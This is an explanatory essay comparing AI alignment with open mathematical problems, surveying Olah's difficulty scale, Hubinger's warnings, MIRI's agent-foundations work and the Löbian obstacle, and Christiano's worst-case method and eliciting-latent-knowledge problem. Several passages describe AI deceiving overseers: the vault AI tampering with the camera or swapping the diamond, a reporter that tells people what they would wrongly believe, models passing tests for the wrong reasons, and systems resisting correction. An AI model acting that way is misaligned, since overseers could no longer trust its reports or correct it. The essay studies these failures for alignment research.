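# Treating AI alignment as an open mathematical problem

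## What it means to compare alignment with an unsolved mathematical problem

AI alignment is the task of making an AI system try to do what its designers or users intend, even when nobody can check its behaviour. An aligned system can still misread an instruction or lack a fact, because alignment concerns what the system tries to do. Researchers disagree about how hard alignment will be for systems more capable than people. Some compare it with a famous open problem in mathematics, most often P versus NP, a question about the limits of computation that Stephen Cook framed in 1971.

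Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave a well-known form of the comparison in a Twitter thread. He drew the difficulty of alignment as a line with five marks: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP, and impossible. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes the same range without the comparisons to other problems. It puts the difficulty of building safe advanced systems "anywhere on the spectrum from very easy to impossible" and divides the range into three scenarios. In the optimistic scenario, existing training methods are already largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is a real possibility, and preventing it takes a substantial scientific and engineering effort. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system broadly more capable than its makers, so nobody should build one.

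Olah marks that range with familiar projects. At the trivial mark, the training that companies already do is nearly enough. The steam engine stands for patient work on a machine whose faults become apparent. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026), a long essay on what the marks mean, gives the basic safety rule for steam in one sentence (never let the pressure burst the boiler), but making the engines reasonably safe took engineers some two centuries and required physicists to develop a new science of heat. Apollo, the American programme that put people on the Moon, stands for a huge undertaking that a government can complete by paying enough people. P versus NP stands for a problem where funding does not guarantee a solution, because solving it requires an idea that nobody has yet had. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, which expands Olah's line into a finer scale, describes the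 last mark as the case where alignment is impossible in principle, so there is no method to find.

In November 2025 Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that it was "still very possible" for alignment to lie at the Apollo level and that little evidence so far ruled this out. He was "somewhat skeptical" of the P versus NP level, though he thought the difficulty could come close to it. He expects trouble because the misbehaviour researchers have met so far is the easy kind, where a person can read what the model did, see the fault and train against it. That stops working once a system does things too complex for its overseers to follow, or once a model behaves well in tests for the wrong reasons. He worries most about training on long projects, such as running a business, because it rewards gathering resources and power.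 Two years earlier he had given this route a 20 to 25 per cent chance of being catastrophic, and he thinks developers have barely reached it. His case therefore rests on difficulties he expects but has not yet observed. If he is right, smooth progress on current models is weak evidence of how hard alignment is.

Other researchers have moved towards the easy end of Olah's line. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, and that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent. But Olah's line orders projects by difficulty, not by how much harm an error could do, so even a problem at the easy end may be dangerous. *If AI alignment is only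 as hard as building the steam engine* recalls that Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam vehicle in 1769 without brakes and allegedly drove it into a wall. Cugnot survived his mistake, but the post raises the concern that the makers of a superintelligent system might not survive theirs.

### P versus NP

A conjecture is a precisely stated mathematical claim that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Each step of a proof follows from earlier steps or from agreed starting points. A proof covers every case, which even a large number of examples does not do. Fermat's last theorem holds that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is greater than 2. By the early 1990s computers had confirmed it for every exponent up to four million, but it remained a conjecture until Andrew Wiles completed a proof in 1994.

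P versus NP concerns two classes of yes-or-no problems. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* gives the standard definitions. A problem belongs to P if some algorithm decides it in polynomial time, meaning its running time on the worst input grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. A problem belongs to NP if every yes answer has a short certificate that an algorithm can check efficiently, and no certificate passes the check when the answer is no. Every problem in P is also in NP. Nobody knows whether the two classes are the same. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for the answer and still lists the question as unsolved.

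For the question of whether a partly filled sudoku can be completed, the certificate is a completed grid. Checking it requires reading each of the 81 cells three times, once each for its row, column and box, or 243 readings in all. A grid with N rows needs 3N² readings, so checking stays fast as grids grow. Finding the completed grid by blind trial is much slower, because 50 empty cells can be filled in 9^50 ways, or about 5 × 10^47. Good solvers do far better on newspaper puzzles, but nobody has found a method that runs in polynomial time on every grid of every size, or proved that none exists. Such a method would also give a fast method for every other problem in NP.

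Much of the difficulty comes from requiring a method to work on the "worst input" or "every grid". Average-case analysis measures how a method performs on typical or randomly drawn inputs. A sudoku solver that stalls on one puzzle in a thousand does well by that measure but fails a worst-case standard, which allows no exceptions. Similarly, an AI model may behave well in the situations its testers happened to sample, but a worst-case standard for alignment requires a method that works whatever the unknown facts about AI systems turn out to be.

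A proof that P and NP differ would have to rule out every possible algorithm, including those that make no sense. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, gives an example of such an algorithm for detecting cliques, which are groups of points in a network that all connect to one another. The algorithm computes the eigenvalues (characteristic numbers) of the network's connection table and reports a clique if two of them at prime-numbered positions differ by more than a set amount. This does not work, but a proof must still rule it out, along with infinitely many others, and mathematicians know no general way to handle such algorithms except by simulating them.

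### Four properties of an open problem

Someone who compares alignment with an unsolved mathematical problem is claiming that it can be stated precisely, that nobody can predict when it will be solved, that solving it takes insight more than labour, and that people would recognise a solution once they had it. A problem closely related to P versus NP, which received two claimed proofs in November 2026, illustrates each of these properties.

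Leslie Valiant posed this relative, VP versus VNP, in 1979. It compares two quantities computed from a square table of numbers with n rows, the determinant and the permanent. Both combine the same n! products, each formed by multiplying n entries, one from each row and column. The determinant subtracts half of these products and adds the rest, while the permanent adds them all. The determinant has small arithmetic circuits, which are networks of additions and multiplications whose size grows only as a power of n. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such circuits. Every term in the conjecture has an exact definition, so people can agree on what would count as an answer even if they disagree about other things.

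The conjecture that VP ≠ VNP stood for 47 years. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released a proof, and OpenAI released a different one about six hours later, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*. Specialists' forecasts for P versus NP itself show how little anyone can say in advance about a proof. In June *Respect the P v NP Problem* predicted that no proof would come in its author's lifetime, from people or machines. In November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson felt for the first time that a proof might not be far off, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*.

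A problem needs insight if more labour with the existing methods would not solve it. Root.cz traces several of the autumn's results to a shared framework built on the geometry of tensors (many-dimensional tables of numbers), which fits the idea that a new way of seeing the problem made the difference. But an internal research version of Claude produced Anthropic's proof, and an AI model can supply a great deal of labour as well as ideas, so it is unclear how much was due to insight and how much to labour.

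Both companies also wrote their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Root.cz reports that Anthropic's version passed three independently written checkers, and RBC-Ukraine reports that Anthropic admitted no human mathematician had yet reviewed the work. A machine can confirm that the steps follow, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement being proved is Valiant's conjecture. Because the statement is exact, they can also rank the two answers. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) says Anthropic's proof shows that a circuit for the permanent needs a size of at least about exp((log n)^(4/3)), while OpenAI's gives a weaker bound, with the exponent 5/4 in place of 4/3. Since n^c equals exp(c log n), both bounds eventually outgrow every fixed power of n, which is all the conjecture requires.

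### Precise and adequate statements

In this section, a problem statement is precise if all its terms are defined, so that everyone would agree whether a given answer solves it. It is adequate if a solution would make real AI systems safe. A statement can have either quality without the other, so an answer that everyone accepts as a solution may still not make AI systems safe.

Even within mathematics, a formal problem can fail to capture the idea behind it. *Respect the P v NP Problem* separates the formal P versus NP conjecture from the intuitive idea that whatever people can verify efficiently they can also compute efficiently. Suppose someone proved that P equals NP with an algorithm that takes n^100 steps. That would settle the formal question, but an input of length 10 would already take 10^100 steps, so the algorithm would break no codes in practice. Ya Libnan's *AI's assault on the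 impossible* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, quotes the cryptographer Nicky Mouha making the same point, that encryption would become breakable in theory but not necessarily in practice. A proof that P differs from NP wouldn't guarantee secure encryption either, because it would show only that some inputs are hard, while a cipher needs almost every randomly chosen key to be hard to find.

A statement of the alignment problem can be too vague to prove or too narrow to cover what people need. "Build an AI system that tries to do what its operators want" comes close to what people need, but there is no agreed formal definition of "trying" or "wanting" for a neural network. "Prove that this program never writes to that file" is precise, but a system that met this requirement could still do harm in many other ways.

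The imprecision matters because researchers use the same phrase for different achievements. Joe Carlsmith, in an essay series titled *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, counts the problem as solved if people build superintelligent agents, can safely draw out their main useful abilities, and gain access to the main benefits without AI systems seizing control. He considers stricter standards but does not require them, including methods that extend safely to the most powerful agents anyone could ever build, the ability of careful developers to keep pace with extremely reckless ones, and permanent security. His definition does not guarantee safety even for the first few decades after superintelligence arrives, which he accepts because whoever met it would have safe, superintelligent help with the remaining problems. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* describes a similar split between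 people who want a technique that works at any level of intelligence and people who would settle for one that holds long enough to produce AI systems that reduce the remaining danger. The same result could count as a solution for one researcher and a partial advance for another, which cannot happen with Valiant's conjecture.

### A claim about difficulty and a claim about the kind of work

Some people compare alignment with an unsolved mathematical problem to say that it is very hard, and others to say that it depends on a change in basic ideas. The first group reads Olah's line as a measure of quantity. In the discussion under *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, one reader proposed replacing the line's labels with a count of person-hours. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* argues that this reading fails at the upper end, because P versus NP has taken far less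 labour than Apollo did, according to the essay's rough, chatbot-made estimates. Apollo would still have taken more if those estimates were wrong by a factor of ten. The essay concludes that, past Apollo, the line measures how far a problem depends on a change in basic ideas that money can't buy.

On that reading, the comparison is a claim about what kind of work alignment needs. The essay describes two beliefs that make it plausible. One is that most current safety work will not carry over to systems far more intelligent than people. The other is that success requires an abstract advance that few researchers are pursuing or that nobody has thought of yet. The essay questions both beliefs, arguing that safety in most fields comes from many layers of precaution and repair.

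A researcher can believe that alignment is about as hard as a famous unsolved mathematical problem without believing that it needs a new theory, or the reverse. Hubinger thinks alignment could be nearly as hard as P versus NP, yet much of the work he recommends is experimental, such as studying the internal computations of models and deliberately building misaligned ones to learn from. Someone else might be convinced that alignment depends on a theory nobody has found yet and still expect that theory within a few years.

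## The view that a missing theory must come first

The nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has long argued that alignment depends on a theory nobody has found yet. Its researchers thought people could build a system more capable than themselves by trial and error, without understanding it, but could not make it safe that way. Two of them, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, turned this belief into a research agenda in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014).

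Soares and Fallenstein start from the claim that good behaviour in tests gives too little reason to trust a system cleverer than its testers. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell set out to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. They used a genetic algorithm, a search that keeps the best candidates and varies them. The search found a design that used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. Tests on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant would never have revealed this trick. Soares and Fallenstein expect a search by a superintelligent system to find much stranger solutions.

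Soares and Fallenstein therefore want an exact description of the problem a system must solve, and an explanation of why the system solves it. The explanation has to wait until somebody builds the system, but researchers can work on the description now. Their example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before and a chess move does not. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by listing every move and every reply to the end of the game, then working backwards from the results. No computer could finish the list, but practical chess programs search part of the same tree of moves. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to do for general intelligence what Shannon had done for chess. They admit that engineers have often built things first and found the theory later, but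 argue that this order is too dangerous when a mistake could be catastrophic.

The agenda covers how to build an agent that reliably pursues its goals, how to make it accept correction when its designers have made mistakes, and how to give it goals that people would want. Most of its open problems concern reliability, and several arise because a real agent is part of the world it reasons about. One involves the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. If a program plays against an exact copy of itself, the two must make the same move. Standard causal reasoning holds the copy's move fixed and recommends betrayal, so both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. To do better, the program has to work out what would happen if it cooperated, even though its code may already guarantee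 that it won't, and nobody had a satisfactory theory of how to reason about such suppositions.

Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that researchers could make progress on immediately, that few others were studying, that mattered for safety in particular, and that nobody could safely hand to an AI system. To illustrate the last condition, they imagine people asking a machine, before anyone had invented probability theory, to find good ways of revising its confidence in claims. The people asking would not know exactly what they wanted, so they could not tell whether the machine had done it.

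### Unlimited computing power

MIRI looked for open problems by asking what people would still be unable to do if the task were much easier. In *MIRI's Approach*, Soares (2015) imagines using a computer the size of Jupiter, with access to factories and laboratories, to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. The computer is fast enough that speed is not a concern, the goal poses no moral difficulty, and diamond has a clear definition (carbon atoms each bonded to four others). Soares says that even then, nobody would know what program to write.

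A slightly different task shows what is missing. Suppose an indestructible box displays a picture, asks questions about it and scores the answers. A program with unlimited computing power could treat every computer program up to some length as a guess about how the box works. It would discard the guesses that don't match what it has seen, give more weight to the simpler ones that remain, and choose the answers that they predict will score well. This is a limited version of AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter described in 2000. The program never needs to look inside its guesses, because only the score matters. If the box could be broken, the best plan would probably be to break it open and change the score.

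No external source gives the program a score for diamond, so it would have to find the carbon atoms in its model of the world and count the ones with the right bonds. It would also have to keep the same goal if a better model of physics replaced atoms as basic objects with protons, neutrons and electrons. Soares concludes that the obstacle is a missing idea, because more computing power would not remove it. MIRI worked on problems of this kind and left to others the problems that people could already solve in principle but not yet in practice.

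Readers of the post objected that the assumption of unlimited computing power might itself create the puzzle. One pointed out that AIXI can use a single, complete model of the world, while any real system would keep several rough models and switch between them as needed. Such a system would never have its only model turn out to contain no carbon atoms. It would still have to match "carbon" in one model with the right particles in another, but the commenter expected ordinary machine learning research to solve that. Jacob Cannell, another commenter, compared AI to computer graphics, where people judge approximations by trying them out and rarely prove anything. Soares replied that people could have said the same about the expert systems of the 1970s, which reasoned from large collections of hand-written rules, until Judea Pearl and others found a mathematical framework for probabilistic reasoning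 that replaced many of the rules. Cannell answered that this framework had displaced expert systems in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks were displacing them in the others.

Events over the following decade supported Cannell's account of how capable systems get built, since the strongest ones are now large neural networks that their makers only partly understand. But MIRI had never claimed that building capable systems required its theory. Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2014 that poorly understood methods might produce superintelligence, and gave this as a reason to work on the theory early. The success of neural networks therefore does not show whether anyone can make such systems safe without the theory.

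### Deconfusion

By 2018 MIRI called what it hoped to achieve "deconfusion". *2018 Update Our New Research Directions*, which Soares (2018) wrote with colleagues, defines this as becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Its example is infinity. A child may wonder how eight plus infinity can still be infinity, and what happens if one subtracts infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. After Georg Cantor and others worked out coherent concepts, an ordinary student could learn to avoid these mistakes.

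Soares thought that people were still confused in this way about the basic terms of alignment. Few people would worry that a Go program might take over the world, even on an enormous computer, because it reasons only about the board. A more general system would reason about the real world, and some dangers arise only in systems that do. Soares could not say what separates the two kinds of reasoning. Having a correct model of the world cannot be the difference, because ancient hunter-gatherers reasoned about the real world while believing that spirits filled the forest. He concluded that "precisely naming a problem is half the battle", and that nobody yet knew how to name this one precisely.

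If he is right, alignment is at an earlier stage than P versus NP. Cook could state his question in 1971 because Alan Turing and Alonzo Church had defined computation in the 1930s, and alignment would still lack such definitions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, made a similar point in a story about people who try to land on the Moon before anyone has discovered calculus or Newton's laws. Even with Apollo's budget, they might not know where to aim. Apollo could succeed through money and organisation partly because calculus and Newton's laws were already nearly three centuries old.

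### The Löbian obstacle

The agenda's problem of self-improvement shows especially well how a vague worry can become a theorem. An AI system might improve itself by designing a more intelligent successor, and the safety of everything that follows would then depend on how well the original system judged its successor. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares say informally that the first agent's reasoning about its future versions has to be reliable even if those versions are far more intelligent than it is. If the agent could work out in advance what its successor would do in every situation, the successor would be no more intelligent, so the agent needs a general argument. An obvious one is that the successor reasons as the agent does, and the agent's reasoning is sound, so the successor's is too.

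In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff examined what happens to this argument if the agent requires proof. Suppose the agent and its successor both use a proof system F, a set of starting assumptions and rules of inference strong enough to do arithmetic. Each takes an action only if F proves the action is safe. Write □P for "F proves P". Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 how to express statements about proofs as statements about numbers, so □P can itself appear in proofs in F.

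The agent now tries to prove that its successor will act safely. It knows that if the successor takes some action, F must have proved that action safe. To conclude that the action really is safe, it needs one more step:

□(the action is safe) → the action is safe

It needs this step for every action the successor might take. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that a system like F can almost never take the step, even though anyone who trusts F would accept it, since it only means that F is right about safety. The theorem, as stated in *Gödel, Löb, and self-referential AI*, is that if F proves □P → P, then F proves P.

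The proof relies on a sentence that refers to itself. Gödel's method gives a sentence L that F proves is equivalent to "if F proves L, then P", or □L → P. Assume F proves □P → P.

1. If F proves L, then F also proves □L → P, because that is what L amounts to. F proves □L as well, because it can check its own proof of L. Together these give P. F can follow this whole argument itself, so F proves □L → □P.
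2. F proves □P → P by assumption. Combined with the first step, this means that F proves □L → P.
3. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so F has now proved L.
4. Since F proves L, it can check that proof and so proves □L.
5. From □L → P and □L, F proves P.

For the agent, this means that F can prove "if F proves this action safe, it is safe" only when F can already prove that the action is safe. An agent that could prove this statement for every action could also prove that every action is safe, including flooding the laboratory. Even if F proves that flooding the laboratory is unsafe, the agent cannot prove that its successor will never find a proof that flooding is safe. Such a guarantee would amount to a proof that F contains no contradictions, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, F cannot prove this about itself unless it does contain a contradiction. Gödel's theorem is the special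 case of Löb's in which P is a false statement such as 0 = 1.

The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker system. Let F₁ be F together with the added assumption that whatever F proves is true. An agent using F₁ can show that a successor using F will act safely. But F₁ cannot prove its own soundness, so an agent needs a still stronger system, F₂, to approve a successor that uses F₁. An agent that starts with F₁₀ could approve a successor using F₉, which could approve one using F₈, and so on until no added assumptions were left. Each successor might think faster and know more about the world, but it could prove less than its maker. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* points out that the same limit applies to people who want to prove that a machine reasons soundly.

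According to *A Simple Model of the Löbstacle*, the strongest of the obvious repairs make the system inconsistent, and some weaker ones let an agent put off its task forever. Suppose an agent has to press a button at some point and trusts tomorrow's version of itself to do it. The agent concludes that it can wait, but every later version reasons the same way, and none of them ever presses the button.

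*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that the problem disappears if the agent may hold beliefs outside its formal system, F. An agent that relies on F must already believe that F is sound, even though F cannot prove it, and that belief also covers proofs in F found by others. This describes fairly well how people trust mathematics. But it drops the requirement that the agent prove its successor safe, which was the reason for using formal logic.

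Progress since then has come mostly from changing what kind of agent the question is about. Soares announced in 2018 that he had solved the original version of the problem and promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually". In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Abram Demski credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the obstacle does not affect agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents would preserve their properties from one version to the next. Twelve years after Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper, Demski sketches results of that sort for agents that choose the action with the best expected outcome.

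### Doubts about relevance

Nobody disputes Löb's theorem, but people disagree about whether it will affect any AI system that gets built. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, asked four of its technical advisers and eight outside experts to review recent MIRI papers anonymously. Soares (2016) quotes the reviewers' doubts and answers them in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*.

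One of the papers describes a partial way around the obstacle, implemented in HOL, a program for checking proofs. An outside reviewer noted that its authors had not yet tried the method on a program that updates itself, and that it might fail at larger scale for reasons nobody could predict. The internal advisers doubted that the problem would arise. One expected real agents to rely mostly on rules of thumb and use logic only where it helped. Another thought that agents could judge their own reliability from the same kinds of evidence people use, and so would probably avoid the difficulty. Soares mostly agreed with the second adviser, noting that people trust themselves more or less well without proving that they are sound.

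He was less willing to accept that rules of thumb would make the question irrelevant. A rule of thumb usually approximates some ideal method, and if the ideal method cannot work, he argued, the approximation probably won't work well either. Self-referential contradictions also occur outside formal logic. A reviewer suggested giving an agent enough added assumptions to last for any chosen number of generations. Soares replied that MIRI had no plan to run agents like these, so finding a large enough number would miss the point. He saw the obstacle as a sign that the best existing models of abstract reasoning fail when the reasoner has to think about itself.

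Demski's account supports the reviewers on the narrow question, since an agent that reasons with probabilities escapes the theorem. It also partly supports Soares, because escaping the theorem did not by itself show that such an agent would keep its goals when it changed itself. Researchers still had to work that out, and they had learned from the failed logical version what to look for.

Other reviewers criticised two papers that led to logical induction, MIRI's later theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical claims. One adviser objected that the papers guaranteed good reasoning only eventually, given unlimited computation. A system could meet that standard and still be certain of something false today, while a system that missed many patterns could be perfectly safe if it estimated its own uncertainty accurately. The adviser preferred work such as double Q-learning,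 which had already improved real systems by correcting a common training method's tendency to overestimate how good its options are. Soares thought that work was valuable but expected other researchers to do it without MIRI's help.

He traced most of the disagreement to two beliefs. He was more pessimistic than the advisers about making advanced AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and more optimistic that basic research could change what kind of advanced AI people build first. A theorem about proof systems doesn't settle either question, so the reviewers could accept every result in the papers and still think the work had little to do with safety.

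MIRI's broader answer was that it never meant its results as designs. Soares wrote that building real AI systems out of theorem provers was "in no way the goal". In an email appended to Soares's comments, Yudkowsky used the example of an off switch to describe how he expects progress to look. At first, people joke that it might be dangerous to be the one holding the switch. Then somebody realises that making an agent indifferent to being switched off is an unsolved problem. Researchers solve it assuming unlimited computing power, and much later they find a version that works with real machine learning. Armstrong's first proposal for such an agent failed completely, but Yudkowsky counted it as progress because anyone who had studied it would know not to build the system without solving the problem.

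This makes the research difficult to judge from outside. A sceptic has much less to check when researchers claim to have become less confused than when mathematicians claim to have proved a conjecture. Soares admitted that MIRI chose its problems partly by mathematical intuition that it found very hard to explain, and he hoped that a record of solved problems would eventually make the work easier to judge.

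### Research in series

Extra researchers speed up a project when they can divide it into parts and work on them in parallel. They help less when each part depends on the one before. If a theory needs five ideas that must be developed one after another, and each takes two years, the work takes ten years however many people join. Soares wrote in 2018 that stating the alignment problem precisely was probably "a serial challenge" of this kind, because people cannot clear up some confusions until they have cleared up others.

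Soares's main example is electromagnetism. Michael Faraday discovered many of its effects through intuitions that he could record only in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell later studied that work and expressed it in a few equations that other physicists could use. A hundred more people in Faraday's position might have produced more notes, but Maxwell needed the notes before he could write the equations. Soares also concluded from this history that small groups often make the important conceptual advances, which spread quickly once the ideas are clear. This was one of his reasons for having MIRI keep most of its research private and spend little effort on persuading the wider field.

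In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argued that paying eminent mathematicians would not produce good alignment work. They had proved their talent in fields where people can quickly tell good results from bad, which he thought was not possible in alignment.

The AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP show that companies can now buy a great deal of mathematical ability. They do not test this claim, because Valiant's conjecture already had an exact statement, and Yudkowsky and Soares were talking about the work that comes before a problem has one.

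MIRI nevertheless thought more people would be useful. In *MIRI's Approach* Soares wrote that a research team of three could tackle only a limited number of problems, and that MIRI could expand the work dramatically. In the 2018 update he reported that new research directions let good engineers from many backgrounds contribute, where previously only an unusual kind of mathematician could speed up the work, and he asked for recruits on that basis. He evidently thought then that some of the work could be done in parallel, though MIRI kept the details private and later turned mainly to policy.

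The historical examples are also selective. *MIRI's Approach* lists Turing, Church, Shannon and Andrey Kolmogorov, who put probability on firm foundations, as evidence that people can build the theory of a subject before they need it. The list includes no one who tried to found a science and failed, so it cannot show how often such attempts succeed. Kolmogorov's case also gives little reason to expect quick progress. Soares himself notes that philosophers and mathematicians had been reasoning their way into paradoxes about probability for hundreds of years before Kolmogorov's work.

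If the work must be done in series, when it starts matters more than how many people eventually join. Soares and Fallenstein gave this kind of reason for starting in 2014, although they thought superintelligent systems might still be decades away. They accepted that starting early might mean studying questions that turned out not to matter, but judged this a smaller risk than having no theory when the systems arrived.

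## The worst-case approach: looking for a method that no plausible story can break

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), also wanted theory to come before the most capable systems. Unlike MIRI, which began with idealised agents, he begins with the kinds of training that companies already use. In *My research methodology* (2021), he describes how he proposes a way to train an AI system and then tries to imagine how it could go badly wrong.

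He wants to rule out egregiously misaligned AI, his term for a system that strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Ordinary mistakes, such as misreading a request, don't count. The training method also has to be competitive, meaning that it costs little more than ordinary training and produces a system about as capable. Otherwise developers would have a strong reason not to use it.

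### Proposing and refuting

Christiano thinks of an algorithm that might work, then looks for a plausible story in which it produces an egregiously misaligned system. If he finds one, he revises the algorithm or tries a different one. If he doesn't, he fills in more of the algorithm's details, because flaws are easier to find in an exact proposal. If he still can't find such a story, the algorithm is ready for experiments. If every algorithm fails, he tries to combine the failure stories into a general explanation of why alignment might be impossible, which he would also count as a success.

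Researchers also have to check that the stories are plausible. One story concerned imitative generalisation, a proposal to search for a model of the world that people can understand and that makes accurate predictions. Christiano imagined an AI that predicts everything by simulating atoms and reads its data directly off a simulated computer. Any account of how the atoms make up people or diamonds would make the model longer without improving its predictions, so the search would leave it out. He then realised the story was impossible, because the computer running the simulation would have to simulate itself in full detail. But the proposal had the same problem with a less extreme model that was merely unlike a human one, so he went back to improving it.

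Aiming at the worst case makes this work resemble mathematics. Most ideas for avoiding egregious misalignment depend on facts that nobody knows yet, such as what neural networks learn and how they change as they get larger. Researchers who want a method that works however those facts turn out don't have to wait for them. They can also reject a proposal without running experiments. Experiments are needed to learn what a training method usually produces, but one coherent story of failure refutes the claim that it always works, just as one set of whole numbers would have refuted Fermat's last theorem. The story can be about a very simple imaginary AI, because the method is supposed to work for that AI too.

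The resemblance to mathematics is weaker when nobody can find a counterexample. Being unable to think of a way a training method could fail would not prove it safe, just as centuries without a counterexample did not prove Fermat's theorem. At best, Christiano expects convincing arguments rather than a proof, and some years of unsuccessful attempts to break the method, followed by practical work on a far larger scale than the theory.

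### Working on both sides of a question

A reader of Christiano's post compared his method with the way computer scientists look for impossibility proofs. *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing* (Lynch, 1989) surveys proofs that groups of communicating computers cannot do some task, or cannot do it within a given limit on resources. Lynch and her colleagues often looked for an algorithm until they got stuck, then tried to prove that none existed, then switched back. She advised against working only on the impossibility proof, because her guesses about whether an algorithm existed had been wrong about half the time.

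In one of Lynch's examples, n programs take turns using a resource and coordinate through a single shared variable. The question is how many values the variable needs so that no program waits forever. Lynch and her colleagues had a lower bound of n/2, under a technical assumption, and were trying to raise it to n. They thought a fair system with fewer than n values was very unlikely, because the variable could not record each program's presence separately. But their attempted proofs kept failing, and the reasons they failed suggested what features a working algorithm would need. They eventually found a complicated algorithm that used only about n/2 values.

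Christiano hopes to learn from failures in the same way. Each failure story describes a difficulty that the next algorithm has to handle, and a cause common to all the stories might show why no algorithm can work.

Lynch also explains why his second kind of success would be hard to reach. People can design algorithms without stating the problem exactly, but she argues that an impossibility proof makes no sense without an exact statement. Early papers on sharing a resource each solved a slightly different problem, so their results were hard to compare. Armin Cremers and Tom Hibbard had to define the problem carefully before they could prove even that two programs can't share a resource fairly using a variable with only two values. In Lynch's experience, the statement usually takes several attempts, since asking for too much makes the task impossible for trivial reasons and asking for too little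 allows trivial solutions. Alignment may be at this stage. If so, researchers could begin without a precise statement, which would be one of the results of their work.

This kind of work also gives reason to doubt that open problems need insight more than labour. *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective*, which came largely out of conversations with Christiano, describes theorists testing guesses on small examples, much as experimenters test theirs on data, rather than sitting in a room and having a brilliant insight. It quotes the mathematician Terence Tao on how people solve major problems. They solve a simplified case, discover what their method relied on, run into counterexamples and borrow methods from other fields, often for years, until the whole problem depends on one key conjecture. A breakthrough then settles an important special case of it. If Tao is right, insight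 matters a great deal, but it comes late and depends on a lot of earlier labour.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

The main example of Christiano's method is eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), a problem that *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes as central to alignment. An AI system may have information that its overseers lack and that would change their minds about what it is doing. ELK is the problem of training the system to report that information, even when people would have believed something else.

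"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. The vault has a camera and many devices for stopping thieves, and an AI operates the devices because they are too complicated for people. Part of the AI is a predictor, which uses the camera's recent images and a possible series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, another model learns to predict their ratings, and the AI searches for actions that would lead to a highly rated video. Some of these actions protect the diamond, but others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the resulting video looks just as good.

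The predictor's internal calculations in some sense account for the tampering, because otherwise it could not have predicted what the camera would show afterwards. Christiano and his co-authors therefore add a reporter to the network. The reporter has access to these calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If its answers were honest, people could reject a bad plan without understanding how it worked.

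The obvious way to train a reporter is to use scenes simple enough for people to be sure what happened, and to reward answers that match theirs. The reporter might then go on to answer harder questions honestly, and the authors find this plausible. But two very different reporters would get perfect scores in training:

- The direct translator finds the predictor's own information about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
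- The human simulator looks at the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would believe.

If people label every training scene correctly, the honest reporter, called the direct translator, gives the same answers as the human simulator and gets the same score. If people make a mistake, the human simulator scores better because it makes the same mistake. Once the AI finds a way of tampering that people can't detect, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator reports that it is safe.

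Christiano and colleagues make the difference more exact by supposing that the predictor and the person both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables, with arrows showing which variables depend on which and probabilities describing how. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the person's has a single variable for where the diamond is. The direct translator calculates the person's variable from the predictor's by going through the points until it finds the diamond. The human simulator copies only the video and the actions into the person's net, then infers everything else as the person would. Real neural networks are much messier, but they use the example because a predictor could work this way, and a method meant to work in every case must work in this one.

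### Two attempted fixes

One way to tell the two reporters apart is to get better labels. One person operates the vault, tries to fool a second person who is watching, and then labels the scene knowing what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could think of, and the operator exploits flaw 9. The observer thinks only of flaws 12, 17 and 90, sees no sign of them, and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. A reporter that imitates the observer gets this scene wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

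The counterexample is a reporter that imitates a more careful observer who checks for all 100 flaws. This reporter detects flaw 9, so it does as well in training as the direct translator. But the AI that later runs the vault might exploit something that no person understands, such as an effect in the transistors that corrupts the computer's memory. Even a perfectly careful human observer would miss this, so the reporter would too.

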